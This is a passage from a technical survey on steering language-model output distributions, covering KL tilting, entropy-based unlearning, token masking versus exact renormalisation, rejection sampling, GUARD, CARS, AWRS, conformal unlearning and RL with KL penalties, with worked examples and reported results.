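The trained models moved much closer to their targets but missed most of them, and did worst with science, the rarest profession. The exact tilt would have met every target, so the errors came from estimating λ or from training. Khalifa and colleagues stopped adjusting λ when the squared error in the averages fell below 0.01. For a single target of 50 per cent, an estimated share of just over 40 per cent would pass that test. Some of the shortfall in the share of women may therefore have come from the estimate of λ rather than from training.

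Smith and colleagues returned to the problem with Gemma-2-9B-IT, a nine-billion-parameter Google model, and asked it for children's stories about people in various professions. Only 18 per cent of its stories about lawyers had a female lawyer. They scored each story −1 for a male character, 1 for a female one and 0 if the gender was unclear, and required an average score of 0 for each profession.

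They tried two methods. One estimates λ and trains towards the tilt, much as Khalifa and colleagues did. The other never estimates λ and instead minimises

(E_q[φ] − c)² + κ KL(q‖p),

where κ sets how much departure from the base model costs. Its ideal solution is also a tilt, but one that stops a little short of the target. In the Punjab example with κ = 0.1, the share would settle at 0.526 instead of 0.50.

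The older method of Khalifa and colleagues reduced the gender imbalance by about 81 per cent. Smith and colleagues' first method reduced it slightly more at the same distance from the base model. Their second method reduced it by up to 94 per cent but moved further from the base model. The second method also handled all 99 protein constraints, and in simulations it removed most of the error with as many as 1,000 constraints. Gender balance improved for four of six professions outside the training set and worsened for the other two.

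Correcting an average can also cause damage that the average doesn't measure. Smith and colleagues used the second method to try to make an image model produce six wildlife species equally often, when about 36 per cent of its wildlife pictures were lions. The total variation distance from equal shares fell from 0.306 to 0.101, but about 8 per cent of the new images showed animals outside the wildlife category, and some blended several animals.

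### Pushing forgotten tokens towards uniform

The term "maximum entropy" has a second use in unlearning that leads to a different distribution. The entropy of q, −Σ q log q, measures how evenly q spreads its probability, and it is highest when all n outcomes have probability 1/n. Since

KL(q‖uniform) = log n − entropy of q,

maximising entropy means finding the distribution closest to uniform. Tilting puts the base distribution p in the place of the uniform one. Several unlearning methods maximise entropy on the forgotten tokens without reference to p, and so they aim to discard the ratios that projection keeps.

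Making the five original cities equally likely lowers Karachi to 0.20 but raises Quetta tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.20. The resulting distribution has a KL divergence of 0.584 nats from the original. A tilt that also lowers Karachi to 0.20 only doubles the probabilities of the other cities, and its divergence is 0.335 nats. The difference is much greater over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. If each city were one token, a uniform distribution would produce one of the five cities only once in 10,000 draws on average.

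*Get Confused Cautiously* (Zhang, Liu and Patras, 2024) maximises entropy to remove memorised passages because gradient ascent, the common alternative, tends to ruin the model. The paper attributes the difference to gradients. The derivative of the loss with respect to a probability p contains only log p in entropy maximisation, but it contains 1/p in label smoothing, which has the same uniform optimum. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the paper's own calculation shows that the 1/p factor cancels once the derivative passes through the softmax. A simpler explanation is that the loss in gradient ascent has no minimum, so training keeps lowering a token's probability however unlikely the token already is. Entropy has a maximum, where the gradient is zero.

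Entropy maximisation with selective optimisation (EMSO) changes only the two attention heads or feed-forward blocks where raising entropy most strongly opposes memorisation. It was tested on 15,000 passages that the GPT-Neo models, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, had memorised. In the largest model, the share of memorised tokens that the model ranked first fell from 0.966 to 0.701. A score for how similar generated text is to human text fell only from 0.790 to 0.713, whereas gradient ascent reduced it to 0.010. Since the model still ranked most memorised tokens first, its output was far from uniform, and much of what EMSO preserved may therefore be due to how little of the network it changed. In an ablation on the smallest model, applying the same loss to all the weights reduced the similarity score to 0.387, compared with 0.602 for the selective version.

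*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a different reason for raising entropy. If training only pushes down the forbidden token, its probability may move to a synonym, leaving the model just as certain and the secret just as exposed. The paper's method, PALU, acts on the first three tokens of each sensitive phrase, on the theory that a wrong start will keep the model from producing the rest. At those positions, it pulls the logits of the original model's 5,000 highest-scoring tokens towards a common value. Elsewhere, a KL penalty keeps the model close to its original predictions.

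On TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, Zhai and colleagues report that PALU gives Llama-2-7B a forget quality of 0.713, where the retrained model scores 1. The best competing methods scored 0.628, and an earlier method that maximises entropy over the whole vocabulary scored 0.002. PALU scored 0.624 for general usefulness, almost the same as the retrained model's 0.627.

Other experiments by Zhai and colleagues count against a strictly uniform target. They tried several values for the common logit, and the average of all the current logits worked better than the value meant to produce a uniform distribution, which proved too strict. They also checked whether the model assigned forgotten texts a higher likelihood than texts it had never seen. On Llama-3.1-8B, the forgotten text had the higher likelihood in 36 per cent of these comparisons for the retrained model but in only 14 per cent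 for PALU. Zhai and colleagues accept this as a trade-off for strong suppression. For data deletion it is a failure, since the forgotten texts stand out as unusually unlikely.

Uniform probabilities also represent ignorance poorly, since a model that had never read about the person would still favour Karachi over Quetta. But the base model's ratios are worth keeping only if they are harmless. If the second-ranked answer is a variant spelling of the removed one, such as "Kurrachee", renormalising raises its probability, whereas flattening the leading candidates lowers it.

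### The Judy Benjamin problem

The tilt is the unique solution when reverse KL is the measure of change, a choice van Fraassen questioned with a story about a lost soldier, Judy Benjamin. The area where she is lost has a Blue half and a Red half, each divided into a Headquarters area and a Second Company area. She considers all four quarters equally likely. Then she hears by radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters area.

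Minimising reverse KL lowers the chance of being in Red from 0.50 to 0.467, even though it seems obvious that this chance should not change, because the message concerns only where she would be within Red. The message is a constraint on an average score. Red Headquarters scores 1, Red Second Company scores −3 and both Blue quarters score 0, and the average must be 0. The solution has exp(4λ) = 3, so λ = 0.275.

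This happens because the divergence is the sum of two terms. The first measures the change in the probability of Red. The second is a measure of the change in the odds within Red, multiplied by the new probability of Red. Making Red slightly less likely reduces the second term by more than it increases the first. Odds of 1 to 3 would have the same effect, so Judy could predict before the message arrived that any odds other than even would make Blue more likely.

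Some replies abandon the rule. Grove (2013), in *Probability Update*, argues that Judy should condition on having received the message, which requires a larger set of possibilities that includes what headquarters might have sent. *Updating Probabilities* (2014) reports that each Blue quarter then stays at 1/4. Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, argue that Jeffrey's rule gives the right answer. According to McCutcheon (2019), in *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, they also favour minimising KL in the other direction. That direction, forward KL, weights the change inside Red by Red's old probability, which is fixed at 0.50, so making Red less likely does not reduce the divergence. But forward KL still cannot handle strict exclusion.

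Defenders of the rule dispute the intuition. On Anubav Vasudevan's reading, as summarised by McCutcheon, Judy assumes that the report leaves out no relevant information. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) argues that an intuitive approach to the case supports the minimum-KL answer, and that the expected result depends on independence assumptions. The rule also has an axiomatic defence. *A Logic for Default Reasoning About Probabilities* (2013) recounts John Shore and Rodney Johnson's proof that any rule of this type that satisfies five axioms must be equivalent to minimising reverse KL.

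The same effect appears when an operator changes the odds within one group of answers. Suppose Lahore and Multan must become equally likely after Karachi's removal. The tilt gives each 0.305, so Punjab's total falls from 0.65 to 0.61, which the operator didn't request. To keep the total at 0.65, the operator has to add it as a second constraint, and both cities then get 0.325. Smith and colleagues avoided the problem in their story experiment by naming the profession in the prompt, so changing the gender balance among lawyers couldn't make stories about lawyers rarer.

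## Excluding whole sequences of text

The calculations so far treated each city as a single outcome, but a language model writes a reply one token at a time. The easiest way to exclude a text is token masking, which sets a token's logit to minus infinity wherever that token would complete the text. Masking gives the renormalised distribution if every reply is one token long, but usually gives a different one for longer replies.

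### What token masking gets wrong

Suppose a model begins its reply with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5. The reply goes on to include text the operator wants to exclude with probability 0.9 if it began with A, and never if it began with B.

| Reply | Base | Whole texts excluded | Tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then excluded text | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| A, then acceptable text | 0.05 | 0.091 | 0.50 |
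| B, then acceptable text | 0.50 | 0.909 | 0.50 |

Excluding whole texts removes 0.45 of the probability and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.55. Masking acts only at the second token, after the model has already written A in half of all replies. It forces all of those replies into the acceptable continuation, which becomes ten times as likely, while the probability of replies beginning with B doesn't change. The masked distribution has a reverse KL of 1.151 nats from the base, compared with 0.598 nats for the distribution that excludes whole texts.

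Masking divides a text's base probability by the share of probability still allowed at each step, so the texts that come closest to an excluded one gain the most. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a ban on the word "malaria". In the renormalised distribution, sentences that start by saying that mosquitoes raise the risk of something become rarer, because that opening usually leads to the banned word. Masking leaves the opening as common as before and makes the model finish with a different word, which may make the sentence false.

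The two methods give similar results when p(E) is small. Both move the same total probability, p(E), from the excluded texts to the acceptable ones without making any acceptable text less likely, so they differ only in how they divide it among those texts. The total variation distance between the results is therefore at most p(E), provided the mask blocks a token only when every possible continuation is excluded. If a model would reveal an address in one reply out of a thousand, masking comes within 0.001 of the exact distribution. In the example with A and B, the distance is 0.409 and the limit is 0.45.

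The largest measured errors come from tasks that exclude nearly every text, such as making a model follow a formal grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a grammar that accepts 17 strings of five binary digits: 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. If a model gives all 17 the same probability, 00000 should appear one time in 17. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) points out that masking produces it half the time, because the first digit is 0 half the time and only zeros may follow. Park and colleagues also asked the language model Mixtral-8x7B for a binary string that ends in 1. Masking to enforce the grammar reduced the share of strings that did so from about 90 per cent to 30 per cent.

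*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports the total variation distance for Qwen3-8B. It ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 for small sets of valid JSON documents and reached 0.996, almost the maximum of 1, for strings of balanced brackets. Without a mask, the model would have produced a valid string of brackets about once in ten million attempts.

### The exact next-token rule

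Generating from the renormalised distribution token by token requires one more quantity. For each prefix, let h(prefix) be the probability that the base model, continuing freely, ends up with an acceptable text. Before the first token, h is the acceptance rate, 1 − p(E). The base model starts with a given prefix and then finishes acceptably with probability p(prefix) × h(prefix), so under the renormalised distribution r a text starts with that prefix with probability

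p(prefix) × h(prefix) / (1 − p(E)).

Dividing this value for the prefix plus one token by the value for the prefix alone gives the rule:

r(token | prefix) = p(token | prefix) × h(prefix + token) / h(prefix).

In the example, h is 0.55 at the start, 0.1 after A and 1 after B. The rule gives A a probability of 0.5 × 0.1/0.55 = 0.091 and B a probability of 0.5 × 1/0.55 = 0.909. When the rule's probabilities are multiplied over a whole acceptable text, every h cancels except the first and the last, which leaves the intended probability, p(text)/(1 − p(E)).

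Park and colleagues call h the expected future grammaticality and describe masking as a crude estimate of it that equals 1 if any valid continuation exists and 0 otherwise. Nie and colleagues prove that masking gives the right next-token probabilities only if h is the same for every allowed token. A prompt is a constraint that causes no error, because requiring a text to start with certain words doesn't change how the model continues after them.

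Computing h means adding up the probabilities of all acceptable continuations. This is feasible for simple rules, such as a banned word, in older n-gram models. These models predict each word from the previous few, so they have a limited number of states, and a program can work backwards through them. In a neural network, the probability of the last token may depend on every earlier one, so no such shortcut exists. Nie and colleagues prove that for general context-free grammars, the kind that describes most programming languages, computing h exactly is as hard as counting the solutions to the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. This holds even if the base model ignores context.

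Estimates of h that take little computation help only slightly. In another bracket test, masking gave a distribution at a total variation distance of 0.418 from the exact one. Estimating h by looking one token ahead reduced the distance to 0.359, and computing h exactly, which is feasible for short strings of brackets, reduced it to 0.014. On some of the JSON sets, looking one token ahead made the result worse.

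### A limit on what training can reach

If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, a network cannot always be trained to give the right next-token probabilities without computing h. Kim and colleagues prove this for autoregressive models, which generate text token by token, that run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. All standard language models compute their next-token probabilities in polynomial time. Under the same assumption, Theorem 1 states that for some polynomial-time autoregressive model and some exclusion rule that a program can check in polynomial time, no polynomial-time autoregressive model has the resulting renormalised distribution.

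The proof uses a logic puzzle known as 3SAT. A puzzle lists several conditions on variables that can each be true or false, and the question is whether any assignment of values meets them all. One of the paper's puzzles has two conditions:

- x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true
- x₁ is false, or x₃ is false

Setting x₁ and x₂ to true and x₃ to false meets both conditions, while setting only x₂ to true breaks the first. Checking a proposed assignment is quick, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for deciding whether a puzzle has a solution. If P ≠ NP, no such method exists.

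Suppose a base model can write any 3SAT puzzle followed by any assignment, and we exclude every text whose assignment fails to solve its puzzle. In the renormalised distribution, a text can begin with a given puzzle if and only if that puzzle has a solution. If a polynomial-time autoregressive model had this distribution, we could multiply the probabilities it assigns to a puzzle's tokens, and the product would be positive exactly when the puzzle is solvable. This would decide 3SAT in polynomial time, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

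A softmax over finite logits never returns zero, so it would fail even without this proof. The proof also covers models that may set logits to minus infinity, but it shows only that some impossible cases exist, and its example is artificial. For an ordinary rule such as "never write this word", Kim and colleagues offer no proof. They say only that they know of no technique that works for neural networks and doubt that there is one.

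### Rejection sampling

A much simpler procedure does produce the renormalised distribution. Rejection sampling draws a complete text from the base model, throws it away if it belongs to E, and repeats until it gets an acceptable one. The probability that the first accepted text is y is the probability of drawing y immediately, plus the probability of drawing it after one rejection, and so on:

p(y) × (1 + p(E) + p(E)² + …) = p(y) / (1 − p(E)).

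This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because the procedure as a whole is not an autoregressive model and has no fixed limit on its running time. The average number of draws it needs is 1 divided by the acceptance rate, which is 1.8 for the example with A and B, and 2.5 for a question that the model answers with Karachi 60 per cent of the time. The reverse KL between the renormalised and base distributions is −log(acceptance rate), so the average number of draws is the exponential of that divergence.

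For most removal requests, redrawing adds little computation. On unrelated prompts the first draw nearly always passes, so the only extra work is the check. However, the number of draws varies, so a service that promises an answer needs to limit it. With a limit of ten and Karachi at 0.60, all ten draws fail about six times in a thousand, and the service must then refuse or return a fixed reply. It also has to finish each text before showing any of it to the user, at least when the rule applies to the text as a whole.

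Rejection sampling takes a lot of compute when acceptable texts are rare. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) says that researchers developed masking because of this inefficiency.

### GUARD

Kim and colleagues combine training with rejection sampling in a method called GUARD. They write g for the renormalised distribution, a′ for the distribution of a trained network that approximates it, and g′ for the distribution that results from rejection sampling with a′. Since g′ never produces an excluded text, training affects only how close the output is to g and how many draws it takes. Theorem 2 links the two:

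KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) − log(acceptance rate of a′).

This equation is the Pythagorean identity again, with the trained network in place of the base model and g′ as its projection. Neither term on the right can be negative, so a small KL(g‖a′) limits both the error and the average number of draws rejection sampling needs. If the divergence is 2 nats, for example, the acceptance rate is at least 0.135, and sampling takes at most 7.4 draws on average. Without training, a′ is the base model, so the error is zero and the divergence equals the negative log of the acceptance rate.

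GUARD works in the following steps:

1. Prompt the base model to satisfy the rule, for example by asking it to use a certain word, and keep the texts that do.
2. Train the network on those texts as a starting point.
3. Continue training with distributional policy gradients, which draw texts from the network being trained and adjust it to lower KL(g‖a′).
4. In use, draw texts from the trained network until one passes the check.

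The first experiment required 30-token texts from Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to contain the string "amazing". The base model's acceptance rate was 0.0023, or about one text in 435. GUARD raised the rate to 0.416, and the divergence of its output from g, KL(g‖g′), was 0.633 nats.

Prompting without training also gave a high acceptance rate, but the texts differed more from g than GUARD's did. "Amazing" appeared mostly near the beginning, and the texts were more alike. On a score for shared word pairs, where lower means more varied, exact samples from g scored 0.315, GUARD's texts 0.342 and the prompted texts 0.438.

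Kim and colleagues also tried a shortcut similar to masking. They let the model write freely and forced "amazing" as the last token if it hadn't appeared by then. The resulting distribution was 6.06 nats from g, almost exactly the base model's distance of −ln 0.0023 = 6.07, because the shortcut leaves texts that use the word naturally as rare as before. Nearly all the other texts it produces are ordinary ones with "amazing" added at the end.

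In the second experiment, a version of GPT-2 trained on short stories had to continue a sad opening and finish with a very positive sentence. A story passed only if a classifier scored its last sentence above 0.98. GUARD raised the acceptance rate from 0.005 to 0.306. As before, its stories were about as varied as exact samples, while stories produced by prompting alone were less varied.

Training in the "amazing" experiment used 800,000 draws, and the trained network then saved about 433 draws per accepted text. Counting only draws, training saves more than it used after roughly 1,850 accepted texts. Kim and colleagues chose rules that the base model almost never satisfies, and note that one can use rejection sampling without training if the base model's acceptance rate is high enough. The rate is usually high enough when removing one person's birthplace, since most replies to most prompts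 already avoid it.

### Learning from failed attempts

Ordinary rejection sampling keeps no record of rejected samples, so it may draw them again. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts with masking and records how much probability it masks after each prefix. From this it calculates an upper limit on h, which it uses in the exact rule for the next sample. In the binary-string example, a first sample of 00000 shows that valid strings starting with 0 have a total probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, not the 0.45 that the first digit alone suggested. ASAp then almost always starts later samples with 1.

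ASAp's estimates never fall below the true h and converge to it as samples accumulate, but the first sample is still drawn with ordinary masking. According to *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), the bias can grow before it disappears, which may take thousands of samples. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes masking and ASAp as versions of one algorithm that goes back after an error, by one token in masking and to the beginning in ASAp. The paper's own method goes back a random distance, which makes it faster than ASAp and less biased than masking.

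CARS, the method of Parys and colleagues, avoids the early bias by continuing to use rejection sampling. Whenever it draws a text, it checks every possible next token at each step and records those that could no longer lead to a valid text. It removes these dead ends from the base distribution, renormalises, and draws again, still discarding any invalid text. Because excluding outcomes in stages gives the same distribution as excluding them all at once, every accepted text, including the first, follows the renormalised distribution exactly. In a small example about sums of binary digits, recording all the dead ends removes about 63 per cent of the probability, compared with about 9 per cent for recording only the failed text.

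Parys and colleagues compared several methods on 1,034 questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to translate into database queries. They measured accuracy as the share of queries that returned the right result.

| Method | Accuracy | Texts drawn per question |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.525 | 1.00 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.576 | 2.06 |
| CARS | 0.578 | 1.11 |
| Adaptive weighted rejection sampling | 0.567 | 10.00 |

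The scores varied by about 0.01 between trials, so the differences among the last three methods may be due to chance, but the gap between them and masking is larger than 0.01. On a harder task, generating XML files for software testing, CARS needed 440 draws to produce 100 valid files, while ordinary rejection sampling did not produce 100 in 2,000 draws.

CARS helps little when a violation appears only late in a text. If a rule requires a certain token at position 20, each failed draw eliminates only one of a huge number of 19-token openings. In one test with database scripts, no exact method produced 100 valid samples from the Qwen models within the 2,000-draw limit.

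### Weighting several drafts

A second problem with masking is that it is slow unless the rule has a special form, because it checks every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, at every step. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) present a faster method, AWRS, in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*. AWRS draws one token and checks it. If the token fails, AWRS removes it and draws again from the rest. The accepted token has the same distribution as under masking, and finding it usually takes only two or three checks. On a pattern-matching task, AWRS took 0.13 seconds per text, while full masking took 6.91 seconds.

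To correct the bias, AWRS also estimates Z, the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step. After accepting a token, it keeps drawing until it accepts another. The estimate is

Ẑ = (1 − ψ) / (n + 1),

where ψ is the total probability of the tokens it rejected before the first acceptance and n is the number it rejected altogether. In the example with A and B, treat the excluded and acceptable continuations after A as one token each, so that Z is 0.1. The estimate is 0.05 with probability 0.90, 0.5 with probability 0.09 and 1 with probability 0.01. Its average is 0.045 + 0.045 + 0.01 = 0.1, which is exactly Z.

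AWRS uses these estimates in sequential Monte Carlo, a technique that generates several drafts in parallel. It multiplies each draft's weight by Ẑ at every step and occasionally replaces low-weight drafts with copies of higher-weight ones. Drafts that begin with A have an average weight of 0.1, and those that begin with B keep a weight of 1. As the number of drafts grows, A's share approaches the correct 0.091. With five drafts and exact weights, choosing one at random in proportion to its weight gives A with a probability of about 0.14, much closer to 0.091 than to masking's 0.5.

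Lipkin and colleagues tested the method on five tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, using five drafts. The middle columns show accuracy, and the last column shows seconds per example for the same three methods in the same order.

| Task | No constraint | Masking distribution | AWRS with five drafts | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.530 | 0.569 | 0.608 | 0.79, 1.07, 5.33 |
| JSON documents | 0.683 | 0.781 | 0.903 | 2.37, 3.78, 10.51 |
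| Planning goals | 0.032 | 0.180 | 0.528 | 1.07, 0.77, 2.62 |
| Molecules | 0.150 | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.52, 0.58, 1.52 |
| Pattern matching | 0.570 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.10, 0.13, 0.36 |

The correction improved scores on three tasks and made no real difference on the other two, where the token-by-token check already blocked every dead end. These scores measure whether the output was right or valid, not whether its distribution was close to the renormalised one. For JSON, accuracy only means the document fits the required format, so part of the gain comes from giving zero weight to invalid documents that the token-by-token check had missed.

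### Conformal unlearning

A request to reveal nothing about a certain person has no precise rules like those of a grammar. *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model, the verifier, to judge each answer. The verifier scores how well the answer avoids the forbidden subject, from 0 to 10, and explains the score. If the score is below a threshold, the first model receives the explanation and tries again. After a maximum number of attempts, the system returns the best answer so far.

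The operator can set the maximum number of attempts using conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets limits from past cases. The operator first runs the procedure without a limit on m sample prompts and records how many attempts each one takes. To succeed on at least 90 per cent of new prompts, the operator sorts these numbers from smallest to largest and uses the one at position 0.9 × (m + 1), rounded up, as the limit. With 99 sample prompts, that is the 90th smallest. A new prompt from the same source is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible ranks, so the probability that it needs no more attempts than the limit is at least 0.9.

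Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested Gemma models of 12 and 27 billion parameters on questions about famous people and about biological, chemical and computer weapons, with Gemini 3 Pro as the verifier. The target was for 90 per cent of answers to be acceptable, and the actual share ranged from 80.7 to 96.4 per cent. It was below the target in seven of the 14 combinations of model and question set, but in six of those seven the shortfall was no more than two percentage points. The average number of attempts ranged from 3.4 to 19.9, and the maximum from 13 to 100. When asked to say when the first Harry Potter book came out without revealing anything about J. K. Rowling, the 27-billion-parameter model needed 21 attempts to give a vague enough answer.

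The guarantee is an average over prompts like those in the sample. It doesn't apply to any particular question or to prompts that someone deliberately chooses to be difficult, and the method fails more often on facts that appear often in the training data. When no attempt passes the verifier, the system still shows the user a rejected answer. An operator who needs strict exclusion would have to return a refusal instead.

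The procedure also is not designed to produce the renormalised distribution. Each new attempt depends on criticism of the previous ones, which pushes the model towards refusals and generalities that the base model would rarely produce. This may be an advantage when the removed answer is true, since renormalising would replace it with a specific wrong one.

### The rule that decides what to exclude

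Every method above takes its rule as given, so its guarantees cover only the texts that the rule excludes, which may differ from those the operator meant to exclude. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of GUARD. A filter for "Karachi" misses "the capital of Sindh" and the old spelling "Kurrachee", and it blocks harmless sentences about flights to Karachi. Even a ban on one word can fail if it works on tokens, because most words can be split into tokens in more than one way. For example, Gemma-2B can write "amazing" as a single token or as "ama" followed by "zing".

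Classifiers and verifiers also make random errors, and repeated attempts amplify them. Suppose a classifier accepts all acceptable texts but also passes 5 per cent of excluded ones. If the base model produces excluded texts 60 per cent of the time, about 7 per cent of the texts returned by rejection sampling are excluded ones (0.03/(0.03 + 0.40)). If it produces them 99.9 per cent of the time, the figure rises to about 98 per cent. An error rate measured on single texts is therefore a poor predictor of the error rate of the final output.

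This weakens another result of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues. They show that if the verifier is wrong with probability ε, the share of truly acceptable answers is at least (1 − α)(1 − ε), where α is the failure rate allowed in calibration. If both are 0.1, the share is at least 81 per cent. But they assume in the proof that the verifier's errors are independent of the answer. A model that keeps trying until the verifier accepts will tend to find the answers that the verifier misjudges. They tested the result by adding errors at random, so the test couldn't detect this. They also used Gemini 3 Pro as both the verifier and the judge of the final answers, so any mistake it makes consistently would go unnoticed.

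The verifier's instructions in those experiments also included the correct answer to each question. To check for a fact it is meant to forget, a deployed system would need to store the fact or look it up. That is acceptable for weapons information but awkward for a private address that the operator has promised to delete. Filtering also leaves the fact in the network's weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filter.

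## Training a model towards the renormalised distribution

Training can build an exclusion into a model's weights, so that it no longer depends on a filter. This requires a target distribution and a measure of how far the network is from it. Reverse KL can be used for both. Minimising KL(q‖p) over distributions q that exclude the chosen outcomes, where p is the model's original distribution, gives the renormalised distribution r as the target. Training then moves the network's own distribution q towards r, and KL(q‖r) is one of several ways to measure the remaining distance.

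Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) for separating the choice of target distribution from the training of the network to match it, because the two steps fail differently. The target may misstate what the operator wants, or the network may not reach it. Go, Korbak and colleagues point out in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) that the choice of divergence wouldn't matter if the network could match the target, since every divergence is smallest when the two distributions are equal. But a softmax never gives an excluded outcome a probability of exactly zero, and for some exclusion rules no efficient autoregressive model can represent the target distribution, so the choice of divergence determines which errors remain.

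### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning draws answers from the network, gives each a score called the reward, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the only goal is a high average reward and one answer scores best, the ideal network gives that answer every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. Even a perfect reward function wouldn't prevent it, which is a problem because the network should give other answers as well as the best one.

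The usual remedy is a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base distribution. Writing R(y) for the reward of answer y, training maximises

J(q) = E_q[R(y)] − β KL(q‖p).

This objective has a target distribution hidden in it:

p_β(y) = p(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ p(y) exp(R(y)/β).

Taking logarithms gives R(y) = β log(p_β(y)/p(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into J cancels p and leaves

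J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q‖p_β).

Since Z doesn't depend on q, maximising J is the same as minimising the reverse KL from q to p_β. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) notes that this divergence differs from the penalty, which compares q with the base distribution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) describes the proof as mathematically the same as the one that justifies variational inference, a standard way of approximating a complicated distribution with a simpler one.

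If every answer but Karachi earns a reward of 1 and Karachi earns 0, the tilted target p_β multiplies Karachi's odds by exp(−1/β). With β = 1, Karachi's probability falls only from 0.60 to 0.356. With β = 0.1, it falls to about 0.00007. The other cities' probabilities keep the same ratios to one another in both cases. Kruszewski and colleagues show that the total variation distance between p_β and r equals the probability that p_β leaves on the excluded set. A small β therefore gives a target very close to r.

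### What a small penalty does to training

A small β also makes the target hard to reach. The gradient of J is

E_q[(R(y) − β log(q(y)/p(y))) ∇log q(y)],

where ∇log q(y) is the change in the weights that raises the probability of y fastest. Only the term with β depends on the ratios among permitted answers, and it vanishes as β approaches zero.

With β = 0.001, the renormalised distribution has J = 0.9991, and a network that always answers Quetta scores 0.9961. A network that keeps the right ratios but answers Karachi once in a hundred times scores only 0.9891. The renormalised distribution leads "always Quetta" by 0.003, which is less than the 0.004 or so that chance typically moves an average reward of 0.99 with 500 samples. At β = 0, the two are tied because neither ever answers Karachi. Kruszewski and colleagues note that some developers set β to zero when an automatic checker supplies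 the reward.

Korbak and colleagues attribute the success of this kind of training to the KL term. Maximising reward without it makes text degenerate, whereas the method of Khalifa and colleagues minimises a divergence without maximising reward and works about as well. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't yet explain some regularities, such as reward growing roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model.

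*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to the average-reward objective, and describes the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the model's current probability for that outcome. Each outcome's probability then becomes proportional to its reward, so without a KL penalty the four permitted cities would each end at 0.25. This prevents collapse but discards the base model's ratios.

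Finite samples cause a further loss of variety. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, analyse training that rewards only the correct answers that appear in a sample from the base model. A sample of 20 would miss Lahore about one time in a hundred, but it would miss Quetta about two times in three. When Quetta is missing, training treats it like Karachi. Gai and colleagues also attribute the loss to likely answers gaining more probability than unlikely ones. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because renormalising does the same. Lahore gains 0.30 and Quetta only 0.03, but both grow by a factor of 2.5. Their remedy gives unlikely correct answers a higher reward, so its target is flatter than r.

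### Mode-seeking and mass-covering fits

When fitting the network to r, reverse KL, KL(q‖r), is infinite and forward KL, KL(r‖q), is finite, which is the opposite of the result for choosing a target. Reverse KL is infinite because the network gives Karachi some probability and r gives it none, so one term divides by zero. Reinforcement learning avoids this only because its target is p_β, which leaves a little probability on Karachi.

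Reverse KL is called mode-seeking because it is large when the network produces answers that are very unlikely under the target, but increases little when the network gives little probability to some of the target's answers. Forward KL is called mass-covering because it grows without limit as the network's probability for any permitted answer approaches zero. It increases modestly when the network produces some unwanted answers.

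The α-divergences connect the two. For α between 0 and 1,

D_α(q, r) = (1 − Σ q(y)^α r(y)^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α)).

This becomes forward KL as α approaches 0 and reverse KL as α approaches 1. Kruszewski and colleagues illustrate the difference with three outcomes, the middle one excluded. The table compares three networks by their divergence from the target, (0.5, 0, 0.5).

| Network | α → 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.99 |
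|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) | 0.416 | 0.750 | 3.47 | 34.1 |
| Uneven (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.570 | 0.576 | 1.33 | 10.3 |
| Very uneven (0.01, 0.10, 0.89) | 1.668 | 1.049 | 1.78 | 10.6 |

The unchanged network is the closest to the target by forward KL, although it still produces the excluded outcome a third of the time. At α = 0.99, the unchanged network is by far the furthest from the target. The two uneven networks score almost the same at this α, even though one of them has nearly stopped producing a permitted outcome.

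Kruszewski and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting the divergence into leakage and shape:

D_α(q, r) = (1 − (1 − q(E))^α) / (α(1 − α)) + (1 − q(E))^α D_α(q_out, r),

where q_out is the network's distribution outside E, rescaled to sum to one. As α approaches 0, the leakage term becomes −log(1 − q(E)), which gives the same equation that GUARD uses. A remaining probability of 0.1 for Karachi then costs 0.105. At α = 0.99 it costs about 10, and the cost grows without limit as α approaches 1, while the shape term remains finite. An operator who cares mainly about leakage would choose a high α, but would have to accept more distortion among the permitted answers.

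### Fine-tuning on filtered samples

The simplest way to minimise forward KL is to draw answers from the base model, discard those in E, and train the network to predict the rest. The surviving answers follow r, so the average training loss is

−Σ r(y) log q(y) = KL(r‖q) − Σ r(y) log r(y).

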